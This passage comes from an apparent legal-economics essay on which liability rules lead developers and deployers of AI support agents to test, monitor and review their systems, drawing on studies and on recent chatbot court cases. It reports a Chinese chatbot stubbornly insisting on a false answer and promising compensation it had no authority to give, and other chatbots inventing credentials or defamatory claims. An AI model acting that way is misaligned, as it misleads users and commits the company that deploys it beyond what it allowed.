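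If accuracy starts at 0.5, the developer would raise it to about 0.637 and the deployer would still check. The firm would build 11 unsound designs per 1,000, and the total gain would be 1,331, well above the total under any of the other rules. If accuracy starts at 0.9, there is much less room for improvement, because developer liability already comes close to the best possible result.

Developers keep their training data and system designs secret, which De Chiara and colleagues cite to defend their assumption, but a buyer can measure how often the answers are right without seeing the training data. In the example, a liable developer starting from 0.9 raises the share of right recommendations from 95% to about 99%, and a few hundred test questions with known answers would usually reveal the difference. Getting those known answers is the harder problem. An architect may wait years to learn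 whether a design was sound, while a shop can look up its refund policy today. Accuracy is probably easier to observe on support desks than in any of the professions De Chiara and colleagues discuss, which strengthens the case for holding the deployer liable when an agent handles customer support.

Published reliability tests could do the same for small deployers that cannot run their own. The tests need to cover the version of the system that the deployer will receive, use tasks similar to its own, and be published before it agrees to a price. If buyers see only how often a system succeeds on a single try, developers can charge for that but not for consistency, so they have little reason to make the system more consistent.

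A developer can also convince buyers by offering an indemnity. De Chiara and colleagues cite Microsoft's pledge to protect paying customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, which they think could commit the company to preventing infringements. In their model, the developer sets the price and captures the whole gain, so it would offer full cover whenever that increased the total gain. From a baseline of 0.9, it would earn 2,601 with the indemnity and 2,360 without it. From a baseline of 0.5, it would earn less with the indemnity, so it would leave the deployer liable, and the deployer would check the output.

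That gives deployer liability an advantage as the starting point. A developer can usually take on more liability by contract, but product liability law often bars it from contracting out of liability, as De Chiara and colleagues note about the European Union's revised directive. The parties can therefore usually move the loss from the deployer to the developer when that is worthwhile, but they may be unable to move it the other way.

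### Deployers that improve the system themselves

In the model, the deployer can check the output but cannot improve the system. This matters most for what De Chiara and colleagues call low-risk activities, which are worth doing even without advice. In the example, building new designs would be low-risk if fewer than one in six were unsound. The deployer then follows every recommendation to build without checking it, whoever is liable. Developer liability is therefore always better for these activities, because only it leads to any investment in the system.

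Routine support questions look similar, since nobody would have a person check every answer about delivery times. Taken literally, the model's result would make the developer pay for every wrong answer. The shop would then have less reason to take precautions that the model leaves out, such as supplying the right policy page, restricting what the agent may do and testing it after each update.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one developer that serves several competing companies, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. Both the developer and the companies can pay for extra safety training. The companies bear the cost of accidents. They see how much the developer has invested before they negotiate its fee, so the developer profits from a safer system even though it isn't liable to anyone.

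The companies in this model add to the developer's safety training until they reach the total they want. If each wants 100 units, it adds 40 when the developer provides 60, and 20 when the developer provides 80. The developer's work helps every company that buys from it, so with enough customers it may do so much that they add nothing. Even then, the developer may invest too little, because it receives only part of the benefit in fees. The companies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's combined profit, since part of what each gains comes at its rivals' expense. Tsoy finds similar results when the developer is liable.

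Tsoy's measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers, so the model cannot establish how much safety training is enough. It does show that a developer that isn't liable may still invest in safety training if its customers are liable and can assess what they are buying.

If the deployer can improve the system, the developer can also rely on it to do so. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study minimum safety standards rather than liability. They find that a weak standard imposed only on the company that adapts a general-purpose system can make the final product less safe, because the developer cuts its own spending, knowing that its customer must make up the difference to meet the standard. In their example with three such customers, safety fell for two. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to Laufer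 and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Their result is a reason for caution about setting low requirements for deployers alone, but it doesn't carry over directly to a rule that makes deployers pay for all the harm.

With many deployers, each one's checking also contributes to tools, legal precedents and safety knowledge that others can use without paying for it (*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, 2026). Deployers therefore check too little when liability is incomplete. For example, a shop that discovers a common way of tricking refund agents helps its competitors if the news gets out, but it has no reason to count that benefit when it decides how much to spend on checking.

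### Many decisions instead of one

De Chiara and colleagues model a single decision in which a person always chooses whether to follow the system. An AI support agent, by contrast, answers thousands of questions a day, often without a person reviewing its answers. Its deployer can learn from the logs how accurate the agent is, and can stop paying for it if the developer has neglected it. Repeated use should therefore make hidden accuracy less of a problem, except just after an update.

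A deployer can also check selectively. It might hold refunds above $200 for approval and let the rest go through. In the model, the deployer checks either everything or nothing, so harm jumps suddenly when checking stops. In practice, harm would probably rise in smaller steps as the deployer stopped checking one type of request after another.

How much the agent may do alone is then a separate decision. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* studies this decision for products such as self-driving vehicles, which may also carry a small risk of harm too large for anyone to pay for in full. Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can improve welfare by discouraging excessive autonomy, even if it reduces research. This argument is weaker for a refund agent, because a company can usually afford to pay for the agent's worst mistakes.

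### If injured people are not fully paid

The results also assume that whoever is liable pays for all the harm. Suppose they pay for only half of it. At a baseline of 0.5, a liable deployer would stop checking, and the number of unsound designs would rise from 15 to 75 per 1,000. A liable developer would still invest, but only half as much, and the number would rise from 55 to 65. Developer liability would then be the better rule at this baseline, where deployer liability had been clearly better.

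Investment shrinks gradually as liability payments fall, but checking stops abruptly once it costs more than it saves. In the example, checking stops when the deployer expects to pay for less than about 57% of the harm.

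## How each rule changes spending on testing, monitoring and human oversight

Outsiders can easily check some precautions but can barely check others. This difference matters more under negligence, where a deployer pays for failing to monitor its agent only if someone can prove the failure. The same company may therefore spend on different precautions under negligence than under strict liability.

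### Precautions that last and precautions that someone must repeat

In *Res Ipsa Loquitur and Compliance Error*, Mark Grady (1994) distinguishes durable precautions, which last for years, from precautions that someone must keep repeating. An airliner's radar is durable, but a pilot has to keep watching the screen. For an AI support agent, a set of test questions and a limit on refunds are durable, while reading conversation logs and reviewing answers attentively must be done repeatedly.

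Courts judge a missing durable precaution by the Hand formula, but they usually demand perfect consistency in repeated precautions. In one of Grady's cases, an amusement park employee had to brake each roller-coaster car at a curve, and the court treated a single miss as negligence. Grady calls this a pocket of strict liability within negligence, because even sensible people sometimes forget, and a court cannot tell whether a person's lapse was rare or habitual.

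A repeated lapse is therefore expensive if it is discovered, but often it isn't. A driver who hits a pedestrian can claim to have been looking, and the pedestrian will have difficulty proving otherwise. Grady notes that reported appeals deal disproportionately with missing equipment, since a court can judge a missing air bag more easily than a failure to look.

Suppose courts can verify that the deployer in the support-agent example tested its agent, but cannot tell whether anyone monitored it.

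| | Negligence | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| Care the deployer chooses | Testing | Testing and monitoring |
| Cost of care | $300,000 | $550,000 |
| Harm to customers | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| **Total cost** | **$1,300,000** | **$1,150,000** |
| Harmful errors a year | 5,000 | 3,000 |

Monitoring would cost the deployer $250,000 a year. It would save the deployer $400,000 in damages under strict liability but nothing under negligence, because the court already regards the deployer as careful. Failing to monitor, which the court does not detect, causes 2,000 more errors and costs society a net $150,000 a year.

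Negligence would give deployers a stronger incentive to monitor if customers could sometimes prove that nobody was monitoring. If that proof made a deployer pay for all 5,000 errors, it would monitor once the chance of proof passed 25%. If it had to pay only for the 2,000 errors that monitoring would have prevented, the chance would have to pass 62.5%.

A court can check some human oversight of an AI agent more easily than it can check where a driver looked, because software can record who opened each conversation and when. Those records could show that nobody opened the logs for a month, but a court would have more trouble finding out whether someone who opened them read them.

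Safety equipment also creates new opportunities for lapses. Grady argues that courts infer negligence more readily when a commercial airliner disappears than when a crab boat sinks because the airliner has more instruments that somebody could have failed to inspect or watch. Similarly, if an alert system flags 10,000 conversations a year and staff overlook 1% of the alerts, the company has a record of 100 lapses. Under negligence, those lapses could cost the company $20,000 at $200 each, which gives it a reason not to install the system. A strictly liable company doesn't have this reason, because it would pay for those 100 errors even without an alert system.

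### What tests reveal

Suppose an agent misstates the refund deadline one time in ten. A single test run will miss the fault 90% of the time, five runs 59% of the time, and 30 runs only 4%. Repeating the same question won't reveal a fault that depends on wording, which only varied questions can find. For example, an agent might always answer "Can I return this?" correctly but always fail when a customer writes "the zip broke and I want my money back".

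Proving that an agent is reliable takes many more tests than finding an obvious fault. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a mathematical study of when to check AI work, uses a standard statistical rule for the number of tests. Dividing three by an error rate gives roughly the number of answers a company must check, without finding an error, to be 95% confident that the agent's true rate is lower. For 0.3%, the company needs about 1,000 correct answers in a row. At 50 cents an answer, the check costs $500, but a deployer that repeated it for 40 types of question after each monthly update would spend $240,000 a year. An agent with an error rate of exactly 0.3% would fail the check 19 times in 20, so the deployer would need either a better agent or a larger sample.

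Tests cannot cover everything a flexible agent might do. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance, and that testing multi-step behaviour thoroughly costs too much for most deployers. The problem is worse for an agent that rebooks flights than for one that answers questions about a returns policy.

Negligence gives companies a fairly good incentive to test their agents, because dated records show that the tests took place, but a weaker incentive to test them well. A company that asks its agent 200 easy questions once each has a test suite to show the court, and few customers with a $200 claim will dispute whether the tests were adequate. Under strict liability, the company gains from asking harder questions, because every fault it finds and fixes reduces the damages it pays.

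A rule that holds liable whoever could have prevented the loss at the lowest cost would split testing between developers and deployers. Developers would test whether their models stick to the text they are given, and deployers would test whether that text is correct. If neither knows in advance which kinds of failure a court will hold it liable for, each may leave the difficult cases to the other.

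### When test results become evidence

Ramakrishnan's worry that companies avoid investigating risks applies to testing, because a customer's lawyer can use test records to help show that a product caused harm and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge can expose the company to punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Ramakrishnan is writing about AI developers, but he points out that lawyers already know the problem from lawsuits over toxic substances.

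Suppose a deployer suspects that its agent mishandles exchanges, and investigating would cost $20,000. There is a 50% chance that the investigation would find a fault that costs customers $200,000 a year and would cost the deployer $50,000 to fix. The table gives the deployer's expected cost in the first year.

| Rule | Deployer does not investigate | Deployer investigates and fixes any fault |
|---|---|---|
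| Strict liability | $100,000 | $45,000 |
| Negligence, if the deployer pays only for faults it knew about | $0 | $45,000 |
| Negligence, if a court would blame it half the time for not investigating | $50,000 | $45,000 |

A deployer investigates under strict liability, but under negligence it investigates only if there is at least a 45% chance that a court would blame it for not investigating.

Ramakrishnan nevertheless considers strict liability a partial solution at most. Suppose the fault costs customers only $40,000 and the fix still costs $50,000. A strictly liable company that knew about the fault would sensibly leave it unfixed and pay the claims. But a jury might treat a memo recording that decision as proof of indifference and add punitive damages, so the company may prefer not to know about the fault. That danger seems small for refund errors and greater for an agent that could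 injure someone.

Proving causation is a separate problem, which Ramakrishnan thinks is worse under strict liability. His example is a developer deciding whether to release a model openly or keep it on its own servers. If an attacker uses an openly released model, victims will find it harder to show which model was involved. The developer gains from being hard to trace under either rule, but only under negligence does it also risk a penalty for choosing the riskier kind of release without good reason.

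Deployers face a similar temptation to delete conversation logs, since a customer whose chat disappears after a day may be unable to prove what the agent said. A strictly liable deployer would save on damages but lose the data it needs for monitoring. Courts could remove most of the temptation by accepting the customer's account whenever the deployer kept no log.

Logs are worth more to a deployer under a rule that makes the cheapest cost avoider pay. If a shop's logs showed that it supplied the right policy and the model did not follow it, the loss would move to the developer, but it would stay with the shop if they showed that the page it supplied was outdated. A careful shop therefore has more reason to keep logs than a careless one.

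Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that fail to look for and disclose harmful incidents, or that fail to hire independent auditors. He doubts that this would be enough for the most advanced AI and wants regulators to directly require investigation.

### Monitoring

A company has to set up several monitoring tools only once, including logging, spending limits and a way to roll back to an earlier version of the agent, and a court can confirm that they exist. But people still have to read a sample of the conversations and respond to alerts, and a company can neglect this work without anyone noticing.

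Suppose an update makes the agent give a harmful wrong answer in one conversation out of 1,000, or about three a day in the support-agent example. If staff read 1% of conversations and always recognise the error, an average of about 100 customers will have received the wrong answer by the time staff find it, at a cost of $20,000. Reading 5% cuts the average to 20 customers and $4,000. Reading the extra conversations at 50 cents each costs $20,000 a year, so the larger sample pays for itself if there are two such faults a year.

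The result depends on how carefully staff read as well as on the sample size. If tired staff recognise the error only half the time, the 1% sample lets through 200 wrong answers instead of 100. A strictly liable deployer pays for the extra 100, so it has a reason to find out how well its staff read. Under negligence, the log doesn't reveal the difference, because it shows the same number of opened conversations in both cases.

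Once staff find a fault, they can limit the damage by rolling back to the old version. If the fault causes about $550 of harm a day, rolling back immediately instead of spending two weeks on a repair saves more than $7,000. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports, from interviews with companies using agents, that some teams keep older models running because a newer model can break a working agent.

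Limits on what the agent can do work even when nobody is watching. A rule that blocks a second charge for the same order prevents an agent from charging a customer forty times. Such limits suit errors that software can recognise, but a spending limit won't stop an agent from giving the wrong refund deadline.

Negligence therefore tends to shift monitoring spending from the people who read the logs to software and limits. Mukherjee and Chang's proposal to treat an agent's safety architecture as evidence of care could strengthen this tendency, because architecture is the part outsiders can inspect. Under strict liability, the company can choose whichever mix prevents the most harm for its money.

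### How well reviewers catch errors

The support-agent example assumes that human review prevents half of the remaining errors, but recent experiments suggest that the share varies greatly with the task and the reviewer.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's work was correct in two tasks, visibly faulty in two, and faulty in a way that passed the supplied checks in two. The researchers told participants that those checks covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden faults for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

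Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They may have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself, so the difference does not prove that longer checks find more faults. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

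Participants fixed 28% of the faults in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions performed. Practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

Professionals can also follow bad advice from AI, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced radiologists' fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

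A randomised trial of AI-assisted pathology looks much more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the AI made pathologists more accurate overall and that accuracy fell after its advice in only 0.6% of observations. The two results are compatible because the radiology figures cover only cases where the advice was wrong, while the 0.6% covers all cases. If a system is rarely wrong, reviewers may rarely be misled overall and still miss most of the errors it does make.

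Incentives may partly explain why studies disagree about automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. It was weak or absent when experts did tasks that resembled their real work. Several of the studies that found it used paid online participants with no stake in the outcome, and the survey suggests they had no incentive to review the advice properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. A support desk will therefore probably miss more errors if staff can approve an answer with one click but must fill in a form to reject it.

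Better tools help if they make the answer easier to verify. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checking debt cases were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with a citation tool than without it, made 47% to 62% fewer errors on three of the legal requirements, and generally worked faster. By contrast, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display of an agent's assumptions and the requirements of its task. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not noticeably more accurate.

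These differences affect what due care should include. If each harmful error cost $400 instead of $200, the loss remaining after testing and monitoring would be $1.2 million. Reviewers who caught half of the remaining errors would save $600,000, more than their $500,000 cost, but reviewers who caught 39% would save only about $470,000. A court that assumed they caught half when they actually caught 39% would require companies to employ reviewers who cost more than they save.

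### How much attention each rule buys

Lijo's model makes it possible to work out how long a reviewer should spend on an answer. Let q be the chance that the answer is wrong, κ the average time needed to find an error that is there, R the cost of correcting it and c the cost of letting it through, all in minutes of the reviewer's time. Checking is worthwhile only if q is above

q† = κ ÷ (c − R),

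and the best checking time is then κ × ln(q ÷ q†).

Suppose the reviewer earns $30 an hour, takes two minutes on average to find an error and needs two minutes to correct it. Under strict liability, an error that gets through costs the deployer $200, or 400 minutes of the reviewer's time. Review is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 2 ÷ (400 − 2), or about 0.5%. After testing and monitoring, the average answer in the example has a 0.3% chance of being wrong, so the deployer doesn't have it reviewed. If an answer about an unusual refund has a 5% chance of being wrong, it is worth reviewing for 4.6 minutes, which cuts the chance of an uncorrected error to 0.5%.

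If the deployer has met the legal standard under negligence and would lose only $20 in future business from each error, the threshold rises to 5.3%, and checking even the unusual refund would cost the company more than it saves. If the court requires an approval step but can't measure the reviewer's attention, the cheapest way to comply is to have someone click "approve" without reading. Customers then lose an average of $10 on each such answer, whereas a proper review would have cut the combined cost of review and errors to about $3.35.

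In Lijo's model, as long as the agent's error rate stays above a threshold, a well-informed reviewer responds to a better agent by checking for less time, so 0.5% of answers still go out wrong. That share falls if each error costs more or if a tool makes errors easier to find. Strict liability raises the cost of errors to the deployer and gives it a reason to buy such tools.

Reviewers also need to know how often the agent errs. Lijo tested this with an AI model that reviewed figures in AI-written company briefs and was given the costs of checks and mistakes. When the prompt gave an error rate one-tenth of the true one, the model checked seven fewer of the nine figures than it did with the true rate, and the share of briefs in which it let a wrong figure through rose from zero to 22.5%. The experiment is directly relevant to companies that use one AI system to check another, but it doesn't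 show that people would respond the same way.

### When the reviewer mainly absorbs blame

A company can add a reviewer to prevent errors or to have someone to blame for them. Nguyen and colleagues compare the shift of blame in their mock-juror experiment to the "moral crumple zone", Elish's term for the excessive responsibility that falls on the person nearest to an automated system.

An employee reviewer gives the deployer little protection if the court examines the review closely. Employers are liable for their employees' carelessness, and by the reasoning in the roller-coaster case, one missed error could be enough to establish it. The reviewer protects the deployer more if the court accepts the existence of an approval step as due care. The conditional rule that De Chiara and colleagues studied, which excuses a deployer that checked, has a similar weakness.

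Personal liability can make reviewers defer more to the machine. *Explainability matters* (2025), a study of healthcare, notes that following the machine's recommendation can seem legally safer. A doctor who overrides a correct recommendation has to explain why, while one who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the machine. Making the hospital pay for both kinds of mistake would give it a reason to reward doctors for making good decisions rather than ones that are easy to defend.

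Companies can also shift review to customers by asking them to confirm each action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents handling computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, for example because it showed a technical command without explaining its effect on the files. A customer who confirms a vaguely described booking change has no better chance of catching the error. If courts treated that confirmation as consent, the deployer would save money without making its agent more reliable.

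Deployers can test human review by mixing known errors into the queue and counting how many their staff catch. This would give staff regular feedback and give a court evidence of how attentive they were. Under negligence, poor results could be used against the company. A strictly liable company already pays for the errors its reviewers miss, so it has more to gain from knowing how many there are.

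### What deployers actually do

Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues surveyed people working on 86 deployed or pilot agents and interviewed 20 teams. Of the surveyed agents, 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark and relied instead on expert feedback or comparing versions in use.

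Of the agents' users, 52% were employees of the company and 40% were external customers. Interviewed teams said they often released agents internally first, because mistakes did less harm there and staff could supervise the agents more easily. Companies were thus already considering errors when they chose their activity level. However, reducing risk was a reason for building an agent in 12% of cases, while productivity was a reason in 80%.

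The survey probably over-represents the researchers' professional contacts, and its results may be out of date after a year because the technology changes quickly. Later evidence suggests that companies have moved towards selective review. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms now offer several levels of human approval. Amazon's, for example, can ask a person to confirm an action or take over and change it. Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain actions to reviewers, and Anthropic and Perplexity have warned that people who see too many requests start approving them without checking them.

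Selective review can be much cheaper with one agent than with another, even when they are almost equally accurate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. If those shares applied to the million questions in the support-agent example, the second system would save the deployer $48,000 a year in review. A strictly liable deployer therefore has a reason to compare how much review each agent needs before choosing one.

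None of these surveys and experiments compares companies under different liability rules, so the predictions about the rules in the table below rest on theory. The last row gives data on care itself.

| | Testing | Monitoring | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Strict liability for the deployer** | Tests as long as the faults found are worth more than the tests cost, but may avoid records that could lead to punitive damages (theory) | Pays for careful reading of logs as well as software, but may be tempted to delete evidence (theory) | Reviews risky answers and allows enough time to find errors (theory) |
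| **Negligence** | Tests enough to satisfy a court, but may avoid investigating suspected faults (theory) | Buys visible software and limits, and spends too little on reading logs (theory) | Adds an approval step if courts require one, with little reason to pay for attention (theory) |
| **Loss on the cheapest cost avoider** | Developers test models and deployers test their own information, with possible gaps between them (theory) | Deployers keep logs that could move a loss to the developer, but monitor less for failures they expect the developer to pay for (theory) | Deployers review mainly the failures they expect to pay for (theory) |
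| **What companies and reviewers have done** | Three-quarters of teams used no formal benchmark (data, 2025) | Some teams kept older models running because upgrades broke their agents (data from interviews, 2025) | Participants fixed 39% of hidden faults in a coding agent's work (data from an experiment, 2026) |

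## What the chatbot cases decided and what they show

Courts have begun to decide who is liable for a chatbot's false statements, often with little evidence of how careful the company was. Five decisions from Canada, Germany and China cover most of what courts have decided so far. Air Canada and a German beauty clinic were deployers that used chatbots to serve their own customers. Google, xAI and a Chinese technology company were developers that ran their own AI services for the public. A clinic can predict most of its visitors' questions and already knows the right answers, while a general-purpose service must handle questions on any subject.

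### The Air Canada decision

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to another page of the website that ruled out applications after the trip.

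Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied for the refund on 17 November. After weeks of emails, an Air Canada representative admitted in February 2023 that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay, and Moffatt went to the tribunal without a lawyer.

The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which is liability for a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relied to their loss. The customer has to prove five things:

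- the company owed the customer a duty of care
- its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading
- it made the statement negligently
- the customer reasonably relied on the statement
- relying on it caused the customer a loss

The duty of care followed from the ordinary relationship between a business and its customer. Moffatt's reliance was reasonable because a customer cannot know that one part of a website is accurate and another is not. The tribunal also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

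Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It considered the chatbot just part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees.

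### Carelessness without evidence about care

In one short paragraph, the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. But the tribunal had no evidence about testing or monitoring, how often the chatbot was wrong, or what a correction would have cost. The airline had not explained what kind of chatbot it was. It argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site, and the tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why customers should have to double-check.

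The tribunal in effect inferred carelessness from a false statement that the company could not explain. Applied this way, negligence works much like strict liability. If courts treated every remaining error in the support-agent example as careless, the deployer's $350,000 yearly gain under negligence would become the same $250,000 loss it makes under strict liability. The agent would stop being worth using once courts found carelessness in more than about 58% of the errors.

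A milder reading is that Air Canada lost because it brought no evidence. The tribunal said it assumed the airline would have produced evidence of a different bereavement fare if it had any. It may have reasoned similarly about care, in which case an airline with good test records could have won. The decision would then be an informal version of the malfunction rule Ramakrishnan proposes, under which an obvious failure counts against a company unless it proves it was careful.

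Air Canada would probably have lost even if the tribunal had weighed the cost of checking the chatbot against the harm from its errors. An employee paid $30 an hour could perhaps compare the chatbot's refund answers with the fare pages in a day, for $240. Moffatt's damages alone, which the technology news site Ars Technica converted to about US$482, were about twice that. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how a tribunal would treat a company that tested its agent thoroughly and still gave one customer a wrong answer.

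Air Canada's chatbot may not have been an AI agent in the current sense. Moffatt used it shortly before ChatGPT's release, and an employee may have written the answer in advance. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v Air Canada*, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. If the answer was scripted, the airline's mistake was much like leaving an outdated page online.

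### The clinic's invented specialists

The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on a chatbot that did generate its own answers. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, used it to answer visitors' questions and book appointments. In April 2025 the chatbot said that the company's two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When questioned further, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine" and "aesthetic treatments", titles that do not exist. Both men are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued under unfair-competition law and won on 12 May 2026 (case 4 UKl 3/25).

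The clinic argued that it could not have foreseen the answers. It said a contractor had built and trained the chatbot using only the clinic's own website texts and FAQs, which contained nothing false about the directors' qualifications. The court held that the clinic's care did not matter, because a company that talks to customers through a technical tool, and has enough influence over that tool, is making the statements itself. Duties to check and monitor were not relevant because the chatbot was not a separate party. Those duties apply when a company creates a risk that someone else will break the rules, as an online marketplace does with its sellers.

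The court added that the clinic would have lost even if liability had depended on carelessness. People considering a cosmetic procedure want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so a careful company would have expected the question and realised that the chatbot might invent an answer. Because the clinic had easily fixed the problem after the association's warning letter, the court concluded that it could have done so before launch.

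This comes much closer to the Hand formula than the Air Canada decision did, since the court considered how likely the question was, how much was at stake for patients and how easy the error was to fix. But it counted only the cost of the fix, not the cost of finding the error. Blocking one known error is nearly always cheap, but it can be expensive to find it beforehand among everything a chatbot might invent about doctors, prices and treatments. The search cost hardly matters here, because any sensible set of tests would include such an obvious question. If courts reasoned the same way about obscure questions, however, almost every error would look careless in hindsight, and negligence would again come close to strict liability.

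Using a repair as evidence of earlier carelessness can also discourage companies from making repairs, which is one reason American courts generally do not allow it. But the clinic had little to gain from delaying the repair, because each further false answer would have exposed it to another complaint.

The contractor's part in building the chatbot did not excuse the clinic either. Under German unfair-competition law, a company is responsible for what contractors do on its behalf. The association could therefore sue the clinic without finding out who had caused the error, and the clinic can bring a claim against the contractor under their contract. Calabresi and Hirschoff's approach would lead to the same arrangement.

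Law firm DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups this judgment with the Air Canada decision as possible signs of "courts effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots tell customers. The Canadian tribunal required carelessness but found it very easily, while the German court did not require it because the association wanted an order to stop rather than compensation. A patient who sued the clinic for money would generally have to show fault, and the court's remarks about foreseeable questions would then matter more than its main ruling.

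### Developers that run their own service

LG München I (2026), decided by a regional court in Munich on 28 May, concerned AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with its search results. Google's autocomplete had suggested searching for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. It also connected the publisher with unrelated companies, although none of the linked websites did so.

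Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and had to act only when someone alerted it to an obvious violation. German courts treat ordinary search results this way because a search engine cannot check the whole internet. The Munich court refused to extend that protection to AI Overviews because the summary contained new statements, in its own words and structure, and only Google could influence the system that produced them. Google could also compare a summary with the pages it was based on. The court therefore held Google directly responsible, without having to find fault. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the theory of liability unusual, although the falsehood itself was ordinary.

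The court pointed out that the publishers would otherwise have had nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the false claims. The publishers were also outsiders rather than customers in this dispute, so Shavell's activity-level argument for strict liability applies in full.

The Munich court considered a narrower rule, under which Google would have to check a summary only after a complaint. It did not need to decide whether that rule applied, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's online form on 2 February 2026, and Google still had not checked the summary. A developer that is responsible from the start has reason to reduce invented connections in all its summaries. Under the narrower rule, it would have reason to answer complaints quickly but much less reason to prevent errors nobody had reported.

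The search term in the Munich case could have complicated the ruling, because a question about a scam can prompt an answer about one, but Google had suggested the term itself. The Hamm court did not decide whether a company is responsible for false answers that a user provokes with leading questions, because the questions about the two doctors were neutral. Deployers therefore do not yet know how far they must protect their agents against customers who push for a particular answer.

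LG Hamburg (2025) is a brief order from Hamburg's regional court. In August 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted on its account on the social network X that Campact, a German campaign organisation, got a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied it. xAI had the burden of supporting the claim but submitted nothing on the point, so the court treated the claim as false. It held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the account. The court did not discuss what xAI had done to prevent errors. Because xAI offered so little defence, the order is a poor guide to how a contested case would end.

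### The Chinese court that found no fault

The Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025, in what Song and Wu (2026) call China's first lawsuit over an AI "hallucination". According to their report, *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a user asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university, and it gave false information about one of the campuses. When the user objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. It admitted the error only after the user supplied the university's own admissions information, and then suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. The user sued for 9,999 yuan, about $1,400.

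The court held that the chatbot's promise did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as the company's agent, that the company had shown no intention to be bound, and that users could not yet reasonably rely on such a promise.

The court then chose a fault rule over strict product liability. It reasoned that the chatbot had no single specific use against which anyone could inspect its quality, and that false information is not usually highly dangerous. It also reasoned that the company had too little ability to foresee and control individual answers, and that strict liability might hold back the industry. Because the user alleged only financial loss, the court could call the company's conduct wrongful only if the company had breached a duty of care.

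The duty requires a provider to keep illegal content out, tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and give a specific warning where major interests are at stake. The provider must also use the technical measures common in its industry to make answers more accurate. The company had put notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents before it answers. The court found that these measures met the duty. It added that the user had proved no loss and that the false answer had not materially affected the decision about where to apply. Neither side appealed.

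The tribunal in Moffatt also required fault, but Air Canada had no evidence that it had taken care, while the Chinese company could point to its notices and technology. Under the same kind of rule, a company can therefore face something close to strict liability or almost no liability, depending on the evidence it brings.

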